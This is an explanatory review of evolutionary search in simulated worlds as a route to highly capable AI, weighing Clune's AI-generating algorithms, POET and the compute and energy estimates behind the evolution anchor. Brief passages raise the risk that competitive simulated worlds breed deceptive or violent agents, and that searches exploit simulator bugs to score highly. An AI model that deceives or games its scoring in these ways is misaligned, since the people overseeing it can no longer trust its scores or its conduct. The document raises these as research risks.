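# Accelerated simulation and evolutionary search as a route to highly capable AI: arguments and objections

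## The proposal and what it would have to get right

Evolutionary search in accelerated simulation is a proposed way of producing highly capable artificial intelligence. Researchers would run many simulated worlds at high speed, score the programs that act in them, keep and vary the best ones, and repeat. The method imitates natural evolution, which produced the human brain without a designer. Developers of today's large language models began by training them on enormous quantities of human-written text. The evolutionary route would rely far less on human material, and nobody would have to understand intelligence well enough to build it by hand. It would need a great deal of computing, a score worth maximising, and simulated worlds that resemble the real one in the respects that matter.

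### The loop

In this literature, an *agent* is a program that receives observations from an *environment* and chooses actions in it. The environment also provides the agent's score, and can be a board game, a physics simulator, a set of office software or an invented planet. Most agents today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights.

A search begins with a *population*, a set of agents that differ, often only by small random changes to their weights. Each agent runs in its own copy of the environment. At every step it receives an observation and computes an action, and the simulator computes what happens next. The run ends when the agent dies, the game finishes or the allotted steps run out. The agent's *fitness* is its score for the run, such as metres walked, games won or, in simulated ecologies, offspring produced. The search discards the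 low scorers and copies the high scorers with new random changes to make the next population. Each such round is a *generation*, and repeating it is called *evolutionary search*.

*Reinforcement learning* improves a single agent instead. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) describes it as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error, with the agent adapting its behaviour from its interactions with the environment. The training algorithm makes actions more likely if a reward follows them and less likely if things go badly.

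Reinforcement learning and selection handle mistakes differently. Suppose an agent plays forty good moves of chess, then gives away its queen and loses. Reinforcement learning can, in principle, trace the loss to the blunder and correct that alone. Selection uses only the result of the game, so it discards the forty good moves along with the bad one. Picking the best of a billion candidates yields about thirty bits of information (a billion is roughly two to the thirtieth power), however much each candidate did before it was scored. But selection works on anything that one can copy, alter and score, including the wiring of a network, the rule by which it learns, or the text of a program. A search can also combine the two methods by selecting among agents that each learn by reinforcement during their lifetimes, much as evolution selected among animals that learn.

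The word "accelerated" covers two speed-ups. A simulator may run faster than real time, and a computing cluster may run many copies of it side by side. Extra copies only increase the number of candidates that can be tested at once. The steps within a life must still run in sequence, and so must the generations, because parents can't be selected until their generation has been tested. If a simulator takes a thousandth of a second per step, a life of a million steps lasts about seventeen minutes no matter how many machines are available, and a thousand generations take at least eleven and a half days.

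Both speed-ups produce more experience per hour, but they don't improve the scoring or make the simulated world more realistic. If a physics engine has a bug that lets a walking robot gain speed by vibrating its feet through the floor, a faster search will just find the bug sooner.

### What a generation costs

The computing bill is a product of a few numbers:

total cost = generations × candidates × steps per candidate × (cost of the agent's step + cost of the environment's step)

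The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A simple neural network does about one multiplication and one addition per weight each time it computes an action, so an agent with a billion weights uses about 2×10^9 FLOP per step. Running one such agent in each of a billion environments for a million steps takes 10^9 × 10^6 × 2×10^9, or about 2×10^24 FLOP, per generation, not counting the computation needed to run the environments. With ten thousand weights per agent, the total falls to about 2×10^19 FLOP.

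We can convert these figures into time by assuming 10,000 processors that each do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a modern AI chip.

| Agent | Environment's step | One generation | Time on 10,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | negligible | 2×10^24 FLOP | 2.3 days |
| 10,000 weights | negligible | 2×10^19 FLOP | 2 seconds |
| 10,000 weights | 10^9 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 28 hours |

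People tend to forget the last row. Shrinking the agent cuts the total computation by a factor of a hundred thousand only if the world takes almost no computation to simulate. If the world takes a billion operations a step, the big agent needs three billion operations a step in total and the tiny one still needs about one billion, a reduction of only a factor of three. The worlds in which advocates expect intelligence to be worth having are also rich ones, so the environment's share of the computation is likely to grow as the project becomes more ambitious.

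A thousand generations of the billion-weight agent would keep the 10,000 processors busy for more than six years, though a well-funded laboratory could shorten this by buying more processors. Estimates of the computation natural evolution used, known as the evolution anchor, are far higher. The agents' short lives are a harder problem. If an agent acts ten times per simulated second, a life of a million steps lasts about 28 hours. A billion agents would together accumulate over three million years of experience per generation, but skills that take a year to acquire and faults that take a year to show could not affect the score. Giving every agent twenty simulated years would multiply the computation required by about 6,300.

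How much computation is affordable also depends on the year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies three annual trends: hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The efficiency figure comes from image and language models and may not apply to a search whose number of operations the formula has already fixed. Without it, growth is a little under fourfold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about 21 months. That is still fast, but it requires spending to keep rising, which Genewein and colleagues do not take for granted.

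### Algorithms that generate AI

Clune (2019) set out an unusually full version of the proposal in *AI-GAs*, short for AI-generating algorithms. These are procedures that start simple and produce general AI by themselves. Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, contrasts them with the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and eventually have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together.

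An AI-generating algorithm would learn three things that people now mostly design. It would search for the network's architecture (its wiring) and for a learning algorithm that lets the resulting agent pick up new tasks quickly. It would also generate environments and their rewards, in an order that suits the learner's current abilities. Clune thinks generating environments is probably the hardest part, and found in 2019 that researchers had done very little on it.

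Clune argues partly from the history of computer vision. Researchers spent decades hand-coding image features, and from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook them. Clune expects learned learning methods to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way. He also argues that Darwinian evolution has already produced intelligence once, which makes his proposal "the only approach that we are certain can work".

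The vision networks that won in 2012 learned from photographs that people had labelled. They learned by following a gradient, the direction in which to change all the weights at once to improve the result fastest. Their success is evidence for learning over hand-design, but hardly for selection or simulated worlds. Clune could accept most of this, because he insists in the paper that AI-generating algorithms are *not* an "evolutionary approach". They need an outer loop that improves learners and an inner loop in which each learner learns, and either gradient methods or evolution can drive the outer loop. On this view, the outer loop's inefficiency doesn't matter so long as it produces a learner that needs few examples to learn a new problem.

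One way to decide what to reward is to name a target, such as a high score on an intelligence test, and build environments that push agents towards it. Clune argues that this fails for ambitious targets, using an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman: give IQ tests to bacteria and breed from the best performers. Every bacterium would score zero, so the test couldn't guide selection until something about as clever as a child already existed. Selecting for a higher score can also lead the search away from the goal. Engineers who set out centuries ago to heat food faster would not have arrived at the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Lehman and Stanley found a similar effect in software. Their "novelty search" ignored the objective and rewarded only new behaviour, and it solved problems on which a search for the objective got stuck.

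Clune therefore prefers an open-ended search, which keeps producing new environments and agents that can cope with them. He expects general intelligence to eventually emerge as the solution to one of these environments. A small working example is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, in which Clune and colleagues had a simulated robot cross obstacle courses. POET starts with an easy course and an agent that learns to cross it. It then copies the course with a slight change, such as a wider gap or a taller stump, and tests the existing agents on the new version. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all of them nor too easy for any. The agent that does best on the new course continues learning there, while the existing pairs of courses and agents continue in parallel. POET also transfers agents between courses, and in many cases an agent from another course got past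 an obstacle where the course's own agent had been stuck.

POET can vary only the hills, gaps and stumps of its courses, so it will never produce an agent that opens doors or plays chess. A richer generator would need a rule for telling useful worlds from pointless ones. Clune suggests rewarding a world if agents trained in earlier worlds learn it faster than beginners do but still have something to learn there. He admits he has no settled answer.

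### Novelty that an observer can learn from

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) propose a formal definition of "open-ended". They imagine a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (designs, game strategies, trained agents) and an observer who tries to predict them. The observer's error in predicting the artifact of time T, after studying everything up to time t, is ℓ(t, T). The system is *novel* if, for any fixed t and every T, there is a later T′ with a higher expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is *learnable* if more study always lowers the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. A system is open-ended if it is both novel and learnable.

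A television showing static fails the test because nothing it shows is new once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels also fails, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Several existing systems are open-ended by this standard, but only for a while. DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants, kept acquiring surprising new abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. They expect POET to level off too, once its agents can cross every terrain that its settings allow. This is a serious finding for the proposal because it means that more computing stops helping once agents have nothing new to learn from their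 world.

Their remedy is to use foundation models, large networks such as language models that have learned from vast amounts of human data. Such a model can make sensible changes to a program or a task description, and it can judge which results a person would find interesting. It can therefore handle the variation and much of the selection, and a learned simulator could supply the worlds. Hughes and colleagues present evolutionary algorithms as one of four overlapping paths, alongside reinforcement learning, self-improvement and automatic task generation. The remedy probably makes the search far more efficient, but it gives up part of the original attraction, because a search that relies on a language model's judgments of what is interesting depends on human data.

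### Experience in place of selection

Silver and Sutton's essay is closer to a criticism of simulation than an argument for it, though people sometimes cite it in support. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that the human data that could still improve a strong system is running out, and that an agent that imitates people cannot discover what people do not know. They want AI to learn from its own experience, using data from agents that act, observe the consequences and keep learning over months or years. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program.

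Silver and Sutton also look back on an "era of simulation", in which reinforcement learning mastered Go, poker, StarCraft II and much else. They write that agents of that kind "did not leap the gap between simulation […] to reality". The simulated problems were closed and each had a single, precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and have many poorly defined rewards. Silver and Sutton would take rewards from measurable events in the world, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or the carbon dioxide level, and have another network combine them to suit the user's request. The user's feedback would then correct the combination over time. This scheme does not require a population of agents or the removal of weaker ones. It still uses simulation as a tool, for instance when an agent predicts the effects of its actions before choosing one.

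Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that the London firm raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever seed round, at a $5 billion valuation. Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence (2026) announced their computing deal in *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, which gives the firm's aim as building the first "superlearner". Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the hardware will include Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors.

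The company's new hires have long worked with simulated worlds. Junhyuk Oh led the reinforcement learning on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, and Wojciech Czarnecki worked on AlphaStar and on teams of agents that played capture-the-flag in a video game. In 2025 Oh was also among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms, which is close to Clune's idea of learning the learning algorithm. Kahn does not say what environments Ineffable's agents will train in, and outsiders cannot judge the plan without knowing that, though they can judge the team and the budget. Investors are betting on learning from experience rather than on evolutionary search.

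### Three questions

Any version of this route has to answer three questions, and a good answer to one of them does little for the others.

The formula gives the amount of computing needed for any proposal that states its numbers, which must include lifetimes long enough for the desired abilities to matter and the computing needed to simulate the world. Clune conceded in 2019 that the required total was unknown and might be orders of magnitude beyond the computers of the day. He hoped researchers could work out what environments did for natural evolution and reproduce it without needing "a planet-sized computer".

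Selecting agents by their score may not produce the agents one wants. A high score may reflect the intended ability, a flaw in the simulator, or luck, and the more candidates a search tries, the more chances it has to find flaws and lucky runs. Clune also worries that worlds where agents must outcompete one another to survive may produce violent or deceptive agents, because those traits help them win. The researcher who set up the contest may not have noticed that it rewarded those traits.

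What the agents learn in simulation must also work outside it. This is hardly a problem for AlphaProof, since a proof that passes the checker is valid everywhere, but it is for agents that must walk on a real floor or deal with a company's customers. Clune calls AI-generating algorithms "a bet on learning in simulated worlds" and expects that no special transfer technique will be needed, because a truly general AI would learn efficiently and could adapt once placed in a robot. That may well be true of a truly general AI, but the search might instead produce an agent that is merely very good at the simulated worlds, and researchers could not tell the two apart from scores in those worlds.

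## Repeating natural evolution on computers: the bill

Natural evolution is the only search process known to have produced human intelligence, so it is the obvious basis for estimating how much computation such a search would need. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to run to repeat it. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the total number of operations. Both figures are far out of reach, and critics have since proposed corrections that change them by many factors of ten. The largest uncertainty is how much of the evolutionary process an engineer could skip.

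### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

Shulman and Bostrom wrote the argument out in steps so that they could test each one:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, we will be able to run genetic algorithms on computers fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the optimising that natural selection did in our past.
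4. So, before long, genetic algorithms will give us results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

A genetic algorithm is a kind of evolutionary search. The evolution of intelligence is "non-hard" if, roughly, most planets with life would eventually produce it. If it took luck that most planets never have, an engineer would have to simulate many Earths where intelligence never evolved to get one where it did. It is hard to tell from Earth's history which is true, because observers only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved.

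The third premise is about computing power. Shulman and Bostrom contrast the argument from evolutionary algorithms with a looser one, the "argument from problem difficulty", which says that if blind evolution could solve the problem, clever engineers will find some way to solve it too. The looser argument needs no estimate of computing power, but it does need confidence in the engineers, which has to come from somewhere other than evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies much less on human ingenuity and much more on hardware.

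### Counting neurons

Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. Computers run on electricity, so nobody needs to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells their energy, which may have taken a large part of all natural selection so far. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider only evolution since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. They count neurons rather than animals because a fitness test for intelligence would plausibly have to simulate a brain as it develops, learns and thinks, and testing the candidates is typically the part of an evolutionary search that takes the most computation.

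Their estimate starts with the roughly 10^19 insects alive at any time. They assume each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, for a total of 10^24. Allowing another factor of ten for birds, mammals, reptiles and small crustaceans raises the total to 10^25. Humans add very little, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

The next step is to estimate the computing power needed to simulate a neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. More detailed models would increase the requirement by three or four orders of magnitude, while coarse ones that treat groups of neurons together could reduce it by two or three. Finally, Shulman and Bostrom want to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, which multiplies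 the required speed by 10^9.

They state the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Their own inputs give this:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | All neurons at natural speed | A billion years in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest | 1 | 10^25 FLOP/s | 10^34 FLOP/s |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^28 FLOP/s | 10^37 FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^31 FLOP/s | 10^40 FLOP/s |
| Most detailed | about 10^10 | 10^35 FLOP/s | 10^44 FLOP/s |

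The high end follows from the inputs, but the low end should be 10^34, not the stated 10^31. The lower figure would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second.

The slip slightly affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of Moore's law (the long-running trend of ever cheaper computing) would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, did 10^16 FLOP/s, and they assumed computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would bring about fifteen tenfold improvements and a machine of 10^31 FLOP/s, just enough for the low end they printed. Reaching the corrected low end of 10^34 would take about 120 years, so the correction strengthens their conclusion.

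Adding processors would not speed up steps that must run in sequence. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means simulating each second of an animal's life in a billionth of a second. If each simulated second requires a thousand successive steps, and each step takes at least a nanosecond on a chip, simulating the billion years would take at least a thousand years.

### The evolution anchor

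Shulman and Bostrom's figures are computing speeds, in FLOP/s, while Cotra's is a total amount of computation, in FLOP. A machine running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs about 3×10^27 FLOP in a year. A total is often more useful for estimating a project's cost, because a large machine can do the same work in a month as a small one does in a decade, as long as the steps can run in parallel.

Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She compared training a model with several processes that might count as the "training" of a human brain, and the research organisation Epoch AI summarises the results. Counting only what one brain computes from birth to age 32 gives a median of about 10^28 FLOP. Three estimates based on the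 brain's processing power and the behaviour of neural networks range from 10^32 to 10^37, and another based on the size of the human genome gives 10^33. The *evolution anchor*, which counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, gives 10^41. Cotra gave it a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast and reserved another 10 per cent for the possibility that all the estimates were much too low.

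Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes Cotra's derivation in full. Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Perhaps 10^21 nematodes, which are tiny worms, are alive at any moment, and Cotra assumed that each one's nervous system does about 10^4 FLOP/s, for a total of 10^25 FLOP/s. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, do nearly as much, about 7×10^24 FLOP/s. But for most of evolutionary history there were few humans or none, while tiny animals were probably always about as common as now. Cotra therefore treated the average ancestor as a nematode and multiplied 10^25 FLOP/s by 10^16 seconds to get 10^41 FLOP.

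In the same unit, Shulman and Bostrom's estimate with simple neurons is 10^37 FLOP/s for a year, or about 3×10^44 FLOP, which is three thousand times Cotra's figure. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so the worms in her estimate have about 3×10^23 neurons in all, each performing about 33 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom assume thirty times as many neurons and thirty times as many operations per second for each one. The remaining factor of three comes from a longer period and from rounding. None of these choices is unreasonable, and modeling neurons in more detail could add several more orders of magnitude.

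### A world for the animals to live in

Both estimates cover the animals' nervous systems but leave out everything around them. Sempere objects that a neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees, touches and eats, so a simulation would have to compute that too. Similarly, a computer training AlphaGo has to keep track of the Go board as well as run the network.

Cotra acknowledged in her report that all of its estimates assume the agent uses much more computation than its environment. She thought this was clearly true for models that work on text, code and images, and noted that game-playing agents already used about as much computation as the games. She was less sure that it held for rich simulated worlds with physics and other creatures.

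Sempere gives a deliberately wide range for the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, from the game Minecraft, at about 5×10^11 FLOP/s, to a whole planet simulated as finely as weather models simulate the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, converted this into totals by assuming the hardware runs for a billion years. Minecraft comes to 5×10^27 FLOP and a global atmosphere to about 4×10^29, both negligible beside 10^41 FLOP. But these totals cover only one game or one atmosphere. One game of Minecraft couldn't hold 10^21 worms, so the totals don't show that simulating the animals' surroundings would take little computation.

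A reader who replied to Sempere tried a better calculation, which gives the environment 4×10^24 FLOP/s. That is less than half of what Cotra allows for the neurons, so it barely changes the total. The Earth's surface is about 5×10^14 square metres, so each ten-metre square would get nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, about as much as a high-end graphics card provides. That would be enough for quite detailed physics, and a modern game uses about that much for a convincing landscape.

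At Cotra's numbers, each square would hold about two hundred million worms, which leaves only some 4,000 operations a second to simulate each worm's soil, chemistry and contact with neighbours. The same reader calculated that a modest graphics card for every worm, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP. The reader doubted that worms needed such detailed simulation and thought a card for every human-sized creature was a better guess. If so, the environment would not take much computation by the standards of the rest of the project. Sempere wasn't persuaded that the squares could run so independently, since animals, water and weather keep crossing the boundaries.

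Another reply was that the environment need not resemble the Earth. Agents might play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom had similarly suggested that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and good eyesight. This may be right, but it gives up much of what made evolution attractive as evidence, because evolution shows only that the Earth's environment was rich enough to produce intelligence, not whether a tournament of simple games would be.

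Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem. They set out to improve on Sempere's range but gave up after about twenty hours of work. Simulating a smaller Earth removes habitats, and simulating it in less detail changes the weather. Including only the detail that human senses can perceive would leave out microbes, which have greatly influenced human evolution. They also saw that estimating the simplest sufficient world would require speculation about what might work, whereas the anchor was meant to rest on what did work.

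The largest figure in the debate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. The essay argues that neurons have no special place in evolution. Brain activity produces learning within a lifetime, but evolution changes DNA over many generations, and an animal's heart and gut affect its survival as surely as its thoughts do. The essay therefore argues that a true upper bound should simulate everything at the level of molecules. It allows one operation per second for each atom and assumes 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and 10^16 seconds. It gives the total as 10^70 FLOP, but these inputs multiply to 10^60, the figure Ahuja and Schmidt use.

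Even 10^60 is too low for a simulation of every atom. Molecular simulations normally advance in steps of around a millionth of a billionth of a second, so one operation per atom per second would be far too few. But it is hard to believe that the position of every atom in every ancestor mattered to the evolution of intelligence. The essay expresses doubt that anyone will ever run into this bound. The calculation is useful mainly as a reminder that "the computation done by evolution" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which parts of nature count as computing.

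### A limit set by sunlight

Ege Erdil, whose estimate Ahuja and Schmidt report, avoided the question of which parts count by estimating the most computing that the Earth's energy supply could have supported. The planet absorbs about 4×10^24 joules a year from the Sun. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, which is about 3×10^-23 joules at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space. The energy the Earth absorbs would therefore allow some 10^47 erasures a year.

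He then made a series of deductions:

- An operation of the kind FLOP measures probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (two or three orders of magnitude).
- Real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy (four or five).
- Most of the Earth's energy does nothing for evolution (two or three).
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure a hundred times as costly (two).

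The result is about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The billion-year total could be as low as 10^43 or as high as 10^46 if all the deductions fall at the same end of their ranges.

This limit on what nervous systems computed seems solid, because scientists know the Earth's energy budget well. But it doesn't limit what a simulation would require. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself: a river flows downhill without computing anything, but a computer simulating it has to calculate where the water goes.

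Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of real bodies. They assume that a joule used by a human yields more computation than an average joule of sunlight, since most sunlight only warms rock and water. Their upper bound is about 2×10^40 FLOP based on the energy the whole body consumes, or 6×10^40 based on the brain alone. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and their best guesses are lower still, between 10^37 and 10^38.

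The agreement with Cotra is less impressive than it looks. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5×10^13 FLOP per joule. Applying that rate to all the sunlight the Earth absorbs in a billion years gives 2×10^47 FLOP. To reach 6×10^40, the model must also exclude all but about three ten-millionths of the energy, presumably because the rest never reached anything that computes. That deduction is probably reasonable in principle, but the answer depends on it more than on the physics. Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that the work is an unpolished draft from a two-month mentorship project.

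### Today's training runs and the world's energy

Ahuja and Schmidt cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train. If the largest training runs have since grown by a little under fourfold a year, the rate at which Genewein and colleagues expect hardware and spending together to grow, they would now take about 3×10^27 FLOP. 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each would need a year at full speed to do that much computation. The nematodes in Cotra's estimate do as much computation as GPT-4's training every two seconds, and as much as the larger run every five minutes.

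The remaining gap is a factor of about 3×10^13. If computing grows a little under fourfold a year, the gap would close in 24 years. Most of that growth comes from increased spending, however, and after 24 years the budget would be more than two billion times today's. If a large run costs a billion dollars now, the evolutionary run would cost more than twenty thousand years of the world's present economic output. With a constant budget, and hardware that gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, closing the gap would take about 77 years.

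Energy makes even that doubtful. A chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s on a kilowatt of power gets 10^12 FLOP from each joule. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would then need 10^29 joules. Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, gives the world's energy use in 2010 as 539 exajoules, or 5.4×10^20 joules. Here is what the various estimates require at those rates:

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Energy in joules | Years of world energy use |
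|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds | 2×10^40 to 6×10^40 | 2×10^28 to 6×10^28 | 40 to 110 million |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 10^29 | 190 million |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3×10^44 | 3×10^32 | 560 billion |
| Erdil | 10^45 | 10^33 | 1.9 trillion |
| Every molecule | 10^60 | 10^48 | 2×10^27 |

World energy use has risen since 2010, which shortens these times somewhat, but Cotra's figure is still well over a hundred million years. The energy that estimate requires is as much as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 25,000 years.

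Better chips would use far less energy, but Landauer's principle still applies to them. At room temperature, and with Erdil's 100 to 1,000 erasures per operation, a perfect conventional computer would need 50 to 500 years of world energy use to perform 10^41 FLOP. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go below that limit. Without it, no improvement in hardware will make a full repeat of evolution practical, so the savings have to come from doing fewer operations.

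### What an engineer could leave out

Evolution had no goal of producing intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which it did so wastefully. Much of the selection was for immune systems that could keep up with evolving parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and evolution does not use the effects of past mutations to avoid similar ones. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so natural selection often works against it, especially where animals die too young to benefit from learning. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, with gradually harder tests. Cotra adds that natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably much larger than an efficient search would use, and that which animals survive often depends on luck.

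These are good reasons to expect a large reduction, but Shulman and Bostrom admit that they can't say how large. It could, "for aught we know", be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting Cotra's figure by five orders of magnitude leaves 10^36 FLOP, still hundreds of millions of times the largest training run. Cutting it by ten leaves 10^31 FLOP, a few thousand times the largest run, which a rich country might hope to reach within a couple of decades. Cutting it by 25 leaves 10^16 FLOP, which a single modern chip can perform in ten seconds.

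The last of these is hard to reconcile with experience. Winfield describes a study by Auerbach and Bongard that evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures until they could cross a ridged, icy landscape. It used a hundred processor-years, or about 3×10^19 FLOP at ten billion operations a second. A better-designed search might have got further, but probably not to human intelligence. A discount of 25 orders of magnitude is believable only if the starting figure is far above Cotra's. With the most detailed neurons, Shulman and Bostrom's total is 3×10^51 FLOP, and the same discount would reduce it to about a tenth of the compute used in today's largest training run.

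Winfield estimated the energy used by our own ancestors, which gives a sense of how much an engineer could save by simulating only them. He traced the human line back through primates, mammals, fish and single cells, guessed how many ancestors were alive at each stage, and added up the energy they used. The total was about 8,000 exajoules, or fifteen years of world energy use at the 2010 rate. In total, living things have captured 5.7×10^12 exajoules by photosynthesis, some seven hundred million times as much.

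The same idea greatly reduces the estimate when applied to nervous systems. Suppose that 10,000 ancestors were alive at any time (about what Winfield assumes for early mammals and fish), that each had a billion neurons, which is generous, and that simulating each neuron takes 1,000 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^32 FLOP. This is a billionth of Cotra's estimate and only about 30,000 times the largest training run today. It would take as much energy as the world uses in ten weeks.

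Winfield regards such a figure as a lower bound because our ancestors did not evolve alone. They ate other species, fled from them and competed with them, and many of the plants they ate depended on insects for pollination. He thinks we almost certainly cannot work out how much of the Earth's life was necessary for humans to evolve. The same doubt applies to Shulman and Bostrom's list. Evolutionary arms races with predators or rivals may have made intelligence advantageous, so an engineer who removes arms races with parasites as wasteful will have to be careful to keep those that favour intelligence.

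Winfield thinks artificial evolution will take far too much energy to produce superhuman AI in the near or medium term, but his numbers can also support a more hopeful reading. Evolving a simple robot controller of perhaps a hundred neurons takes about 100 candidates for 1,000 generations. A desktop computer can do this in ten hours using 9,000 kilojoules, or 90 joules for each candidate tested. Winfield estimates that simulating a brain with as many connections as a human's would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy. If 100,000 candidates were still enough, the whole search would use between 0.1 and 9 exajoules, less than 2 per cent of a year's world energy use. The size of a human brain therefore does not by itself make the search infeasible. The energy needed also depends on how many such brains the search must test and for how long. Winfield expects complex creatures to need longer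 tests and whole ecosystems of other evolving creatures around them, but nobody has evolved anything complex enough to check this.

Because there is no estimate of the savings, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the third premise lacks support. Someone who still wants to argue from evolution has to rely on the argument from problem difficulty and trust engineers to find a method other than repeating evolution.

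### Whether the anchor constrains anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued, in Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, that progress comes from new kinds of algorithm, so the amount of computing one method used is a poor guide to what a different method will need. Nobody could have got AlphaGo by running the search methods of early chess programs on vast computing power. Scott Alexander, a blogger who reviewed the dispute, compared Cotra's method to a Victorian scientist predicting the first spaceship by extrapolating the size of ships until one was as big as the Moon.

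Some who disagreed with Yudkowsky replied that new algorithms mostly appear soon after there is enough computing power to make them work, so it remains a fair guide to progress. Others said he had misread the report, and that the evolution anchor was only ever meant as a loose upper bound, not as a prediction of how anyone would build AI.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against using the anchor to predict a date. It is weaker against someone who proposes to evolve intelligence in simulation, because that person has chosen the method and must supply the computation it requires. Even then, the anchor is a poor upper bound. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment and the possibility that Earth was lucky, and Cotra wrote that the evolution hypothesis should leave substantial room for needing more computation than evolution used. In her forecast, the anchor gives only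 about an even chance of affordable transformative AI by 2090, even assuming that better algorithms will cut the required computation by up to five orders of magnitude.

The anchor has mattered less as AI has improved. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of the report, would reduce the anchor's weight from 10 per cent to 3 per cent because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Sempere had considered it the most forceful part of the case for AI this century. He found it less forceful once he noticed that it left out the environment, but he recommended only small changes to forecasts. In 2022, Cotra moved her own forecast earlier, partly because larger neural networks had kept getting better without any major setback. Ahuja and Schmidt think that forecasters can now extrapolate from the abilities of real systems and need biological comparisons less.

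That is sensible advice for predicting when AI will arrive, but the real systems are mostly language models, and they are not evidence that evolution in simulation now takes less computation. They learned from people, whose brains evolution had already produced, while a search that starts with random networks in an empty world has no such help.

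## What the success of natural evolution shows

Even a search as large as the evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, might fail to produce highly capable AI. The fact that evolution produced intelligent life on Earth is weaker evidence that such a search would succeed than it seems, because if evolution had failed here, nobody would exist to observe it.

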